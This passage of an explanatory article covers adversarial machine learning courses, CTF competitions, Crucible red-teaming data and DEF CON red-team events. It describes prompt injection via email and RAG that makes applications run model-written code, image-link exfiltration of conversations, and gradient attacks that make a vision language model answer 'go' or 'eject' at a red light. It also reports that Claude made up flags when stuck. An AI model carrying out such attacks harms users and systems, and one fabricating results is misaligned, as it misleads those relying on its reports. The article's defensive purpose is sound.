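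The instructors also reported that most people were "just beginning their journey". This was their impression from two days of talking to professionals in different industries, not the result of a test or survey. It still suggests that the course was right to start with the basics.

NVIDIA announced a second edition of the course for Black Hat's European conference, on 4 and 5 December 2023. Black Hat (2023) says the course is accessible to both data scientists and security practitioners and counts as 16 credits of training.

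In 2024 NVIDIA taught the course with Pearce's company, Dreadnode. It ran twice at Black Hat USA, on 3–4 and 5–6 August. NVIDIA's *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON* lists the instructors as Harang, Pearce and Erick Galinkin, a research scientist at NVIDIA. The outline was much the same, but the introduction now covered PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and membership inference had moved from its own module into the practical labs. After the teaching, students worked through the labs at their own pace, altering images to fool a classifier, poisoning training data and trying prompt injection. NVIDIA says attendees ranged from data scientists and security engineers to heads of security.

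Lucas's part in the course is unclear. NVIDIA's account of the 2023 edition is written on behalf of the AI Red Team, which included Lucas, but does not name the instructors. NVIDIA's *Posts by John Irwin* and Pearce's author page both list that account. Lucas's own biography describes him as passionate about machine learning security education but does not mention the course. He may have contributed material, but he was not one of the three instructors NVIDIA named for 2024.

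People who could not get to Las Vegas can take a self-paced version, *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, through NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute.

### Course or competition

A course takes everyone through all the attacks, while players in a competition choose which challenges to try, and many stop early. A player who finished the 2023 event with nine flags could have got them from the test challenge and the eight secret-guarding puzzles, without altering an image or looking at a dataset.

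A teacher can also clear up a misunderstanding quickly. The answer to Count MNIST, a 2023 puzzle, was a table of how often each of the 256 possible pixel values occurred in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 19-flag player found the hint more confusing than helpful, called the puzzle "really silly" and gave up. Counting pixel values is easy, so nearly all the difficulty was in working out what the puzzle's author wanted.

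On the other hand, students in a course module called "Evasion" already know which attack to use. Granny's players had to choose between searching for a matching model and sending thousands of queries, as a real attacker would. They also had weeks to try and fail, and could read other people's solutions afterwards. For someone who knows the basics, comparing three solutions to Granny may be more useful than another lecture on evasion.

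Dreadnode's practice platform, Crucible, has hosted Granny since the competition, and learners can take as long as they like. Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* sorts the puzzles by technique, including prompt injection, inversion and model fingerprinting (identifying a model from its answers, as ir2718 did). The categories do not include poisoning, which had a module in the course.

AI tools have since made competition results harder to interpret. In 2023, conor-99 used GPT-4 to generate possible solutions to Pickle. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that organisers had since adopted very different rules on AI. Some national finals banned it and had supervisors walk around the room. The DEF CON CTF qualifiers, which are separate from the AI Village's contest, allowed AI but did not let it solve a challenge outright, and players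 could declare how much they had used. DiceCTF had no policy, and players effectively needed AI to compete seriously. A student on a course can also give the exercises to an AI, but would gain no prize or ranking by doing so.

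## Lucas's later advice and the evidence on whether competitions teach

Lucas's recent writing is mainly for people who build applications. On 2 October 2025 NVIDIA published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which appears on the author pages of Lucas, Rich Harang, Erick Galinkin and Leon Derczynski. It describes three weaknesses that the team kept finding when it assessed language model applications before release. It also gives a fix for each weakness, usually in the software around the model, whereas HackThisAI left players to work out their own defences.

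### Three recurring weaknesses

The most serious is running code that a model has written. For example, when a user asks for a chart of last year's sales, the application has the model write Python and passes it to `exec` or `eval`, functions that run text as code. Developers often start with charts and then use the same shortcut for calculations and database queries. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write malicious code, which the application then runs with whatever access it has. Filters may not stop this. In one of the team's tests, part of the prompt got past the filters, another part worked around instructions that a software library had added, and the rest was the command.

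The authors recommend that the program read the model's reply only to find out what to do, then call one of a short list of approved functions. For the chart, the model might reply "bar chart, sales, by month", and ordinary code would draw it. If an application must run model-written code, it should use a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach the rest of the system. In HackThisAI, Lucas had explained that fooling a classifier lets an attacker choose which part of a program runs next. With `exec`, the attacker can also write the code that runs.

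Another weakness affects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. Users can often see documents they shouldn't. The permissions may have been wrong in the original system, the application may have copied everything using one access key with excessive permissions, or a change in permissions may not have reached the copy yet. Developers can catch this by reviewing early how the application checks each user's rights.

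Outsiders can also add text to the store. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can put instructions into the prompt by sending a message. This is hard to fix, because an assistant that summarises email has to read it. The advice is to let users exclude external mail or search it separately, check that retrieved text is on topic, and keep a tightly controlled set of documents for subjects such as human resources.

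The team also still finds chat windows that display images and links from a model's output, although Johann Rehberger published an attack that exploits this in mid-2023. To show an image, a browser requests it from the address in the reply, and that address can carry data. An injected instruction can make the model add the user's conversation, in encoded form, to an image address on the attacker's server. When the browser requests the image, the conversation appears in the server's logs without the user clicking anything. Applications can prevent this by loading images only from approved sites. They can also show the full address of a link before opening it, strip links and formatting from replies or, as a last resort, turn off such content completely.

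A single hostile email can exploit both problems by delivering the instruction and then using an image to send the data out. An application that has to read external mail can still prevent this theft by blocking the image. The team has assessed dozens of applications but gives no count for each weakness, so readers can't check its ranking.

### A traffic light that means "eject"

Lucas returned to evasion in *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, which NVIDIA published on 28 January 2026. The image classifiers in the 2022 puzzles chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a vision language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Lucas used PaliGemma 2, which converts the picture into tokens, joins them to the question's tokens and passes them all to a language model.

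He gave it a photograph of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", and it answered "stop". In his scenario the attacker can alter the picture but not the question, and has white-box access while preparing the attack. Lucas used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change small. The loss was:

loss = −(z_go − z_stop)

Here z_go and z_stop are the model's raw scores for the two words. The model outputs the token with the highest score, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards "go".

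| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.13 | 11.81 |
| 8 | 9.06 | 13.25 |
| 12 | 6.97 | 13.56 |
| 20 | 5.56 | 13.69 |

By the eighth step, the model scored "go" higher than "stop". Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so by step 20 the model was about 3,400 times as likely to answer "go" as "stop".

Lucas then ran the same procedure with "eject" as the target, and the model answered "eject". A classifier with two labels could not have given that answer. A vision language model is in effect a classifier with as many labels as it has tokens, so an attacker can produce answers that the developers never considered. If a car's software braked on "stop" and drove on anything else, "eject" would send the car through the red light. Software that braked on anything except "go" would handle "eject" safely but would still drive on a false "go". Lucas advises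 developers to check inputs and outputs and to have separate safety controls.

He also tried altering only a white square within the picture, to imitate a sticker. He thought a real sticker was unlikely to work because the result depended so heavily on exact placement, although training it on randomly moved, rotated and brightened versions would make it more reliable. The method may suit attacks on software agents that read screenshots, because an attacker can buy a banner advertisement, and it need not look innocent if no person is watching. The experiment shows that the old technique still works, but it covered only one model and an attacker with full access, so it doesn't measure the success rate against products in use.

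### Interest and learning

Lucas wrote his puzzles because he thought people needed practice. The thousands of entries in the village's competitions show that many people were interested, but not that they learned anything. Published solutions are better evidence of skill, but players may have had that skill already. Sven Cattell, the village's founder, recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that he wrote easy Math puzzles for its CTF to teach hackers a little mathematics and, above all, how to use NumPy. Experienced players finished them in an hour and earned the same flags as a beginner who had spent a week learning NumPy.

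A proper test would give players new problems before and after the competition and compare the players with people who had spent the same time on a course. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the 2022 or 2023 event. A small study from Carnegie Mellon University comes closest, although it used different puzzles.

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues first surveyed 12 professionals. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, and none mentioned CTFs when asked to explain how in one sentence. The researchers then recruited 15 students who were "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid each $50 for an hour-long session. About 93% of the students had played in CTFs, and ten specialised in information security.

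The students had 15 minutes for each of two puzzles. In the first, they typed sentences into a program that retrained itself after every entry, until it could classify six test sentences with at least 80% confidence. In the second, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake one kind of cookie for another product. Twelve students solved the first puzzle and none solved the second, which was the only actual attack in the study. The first puzzle showed them how new data changes a model, but they solved it by improving the model.

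The students also answered questions about their attitudes before and after the puzzles. Afterwards, more of them thought CTFs were a good way to learn subjects such as machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they agreed slightly less that CTFs were good for learning security.

The researchers concluded that CTFs engage students' interest, which is a reasonable reading of these answers. They had no comparison group and did not test what the students could do afterwards. Some students said they would have needed about 30 minutes for the second puzzle, so they may have failed because of the time limit. The study provides very little evidence about Lucas's events, where players had weeks to work on a puzzle, could read discussions and chose from more than 20 challenges.

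### What Crucible's records show

Crucible, Dreadnode's practice platform, provides much more data. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one made 37,698. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

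The researchers compared people who typed their messages by hand with people who used a program to send them. They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those done entirely by hand. About one case in twenty involved automation. On Spanglish, one of the village's 2023 puzzles, the rates were 80% with automation and 37% by hand, but only about five people had automated it. On the third What is the Flag puzzle, the two methods worked equally well.

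These figures don't prove that automation caused the difference. People who can write such a program probably already know more, and they may also be more persistent. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. The researchers also had to infer from timing, volume and content which sessions were automated, and they expect that they mislabelled some manual ones. Successful manual users were usually faster, but the researchers point out that this comparison is biased because people rarely write a program for a puzzle that takes two minutes.

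The two methods also give different kinds of practice. Someone working by hand reads each refusal and thinks of another way to ask, while someone who automates has to decide what to vary, recognise success in the output and keep track of what has failed. Players did much the same when they wrote a hill-climbing program for Granny. But a program can find a flag on its 600th try without its author learning why that message worked.

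Professionals disagree about which skill matters more. According to NVIDIA, a study by its researchers and academic colleagues lists manual work among the defining features of language model red teaming. Dreadnode has moved towards automation. Its *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an agent that turns an operator's plain-language goals into tests and runs them.

Researchers could use Crucible's records to study learning directly, by checking whether users solve their fifth challenge more easily than their first, after adjusting for differences in difficulty. Mulla and colleagues compared methods instead.

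### The Generative Red Team events

The AI Village also began running events that tested real language models. The idea came from DEF CON 30, where Cattell set up image generators at a demonstration table and showed people how to break them. He writes in the AI Village recap that the demonstration "did not teach people ML Sec" (machine learning security) but might have encouraged some to learn it.

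The first Generative Red Team took place at DEF CON 31 in 2023, separately from that year's Kaggle competition. There, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Players earned points for making a model misbehave, in challenges such as "bad math" and "credit card". Conversations averaged about ten turns. Cattell advises future organisers to limit turns in easier challenges, because a player who gets only one message per attempt has to try many approaches.

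He later criticised his own event. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, which tl;dr sec reproduces, he called it "misnamed" because testing a model for bias or offensive remarks involves no adversary and so is not really red teaming. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reports that he called AI red teaming "B.S." in DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack*. He argued that a small team will always miss some use of a general-purpose model. He also thought the public could not red-team a model properly when its documentation was fragmented and its evaluations inadequate, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*.

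The village had already changed the format for DEF CON 32 in 2024. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that a single bad answer proves little, because a model's outputs are partly random. Participants now had to show a tendency. For example, someone might report that a model wrongly refused 40 of 200 requests in one dialect and only four of the same 200 in another. Participants compared the model with its model card, which stated its purpose and intended behaviour. The developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts could settle the matter if a participant disagreed. The organisers paid small bounties for accepted reports. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this event as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

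It also showed that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty, though the organisers had assumed they were sound. They therefore planned to pay participants at DEF CON 33 in 2025 for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations themselves. The organisers also admit in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the first event's CTF format had not uncovered any unknown flaws.

Cattell and other DEF CON organisers want a public system for tracking AI flaws, modelled on the CVE catalogue of software flaws, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Lucas's author page lists an article in favour of a narrower role for the existing catalogue, *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

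Cattell's criticism is about finding unknown flaws, which Lucas's competitions never set out to do. Their designers built in the weaknesses for players to practice on. But these CTF puzzles rarely train players to establish how often a failure happens and whether it matters, because a player can stop after one success. The later events required that skill, and professionals usually need it too.

### AI systems as players

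At DEF CON 33, Keane Lucas of Anthropic, who is not Joe Lucas, gave a talk about entering Claude in seven security competitions. In one, Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025). Anthropic reports that in another it solved 19 of 20 and came 30th out of 161 teams. Claude solved nothing at the much harder PlaidCTF, and it made up flags when it was stuck, according to the abstract in DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025).

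*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 Crucible puzzles, including many from the village's competitions. It cites the 2023 competition as the work of "Joe Lucas et al.", which is the clearest evidence that he helped to create it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 puzzles at least once in ten tries. It solved Bad to Good and Baseball, two titles from HackThisAI, every time. No model solved Granny, Passphrase, Pixelated or Inversion, but the models tested all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

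By April 2026, teams were winning contests by running several AI models at once. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that used a fast model for easy challenges, a slower one for hard ones, and a third to pass on discoveries and restart any model that got stuck. At that time, AI still could not solve most challenges on its own at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON's main CTF.

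Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* compares three years of results from one competition. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, and fifteen did in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours into the 2024 contest and 13.8 hours into the 2026 contest. The challenges, the players and their tools had all changed, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether anyone had become more skilled. At a separate contest in November 2025, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, but the AI teams were faster.

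A score from an unsupervised online contest now measures what a person and their software can do together. A high rank may mean the player understands the attacks, manages AI agents well or can afford to run more of them. Organisers who want to measure human skill have to control the conditions, as EPFL (2026) did by banning language models from an in-person final. Others have made AI use part of the exercise. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) describes a contest there that Google and Airbus built around using AI.

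Scores from the village's 2022 competition are easier to interpret, because it ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.
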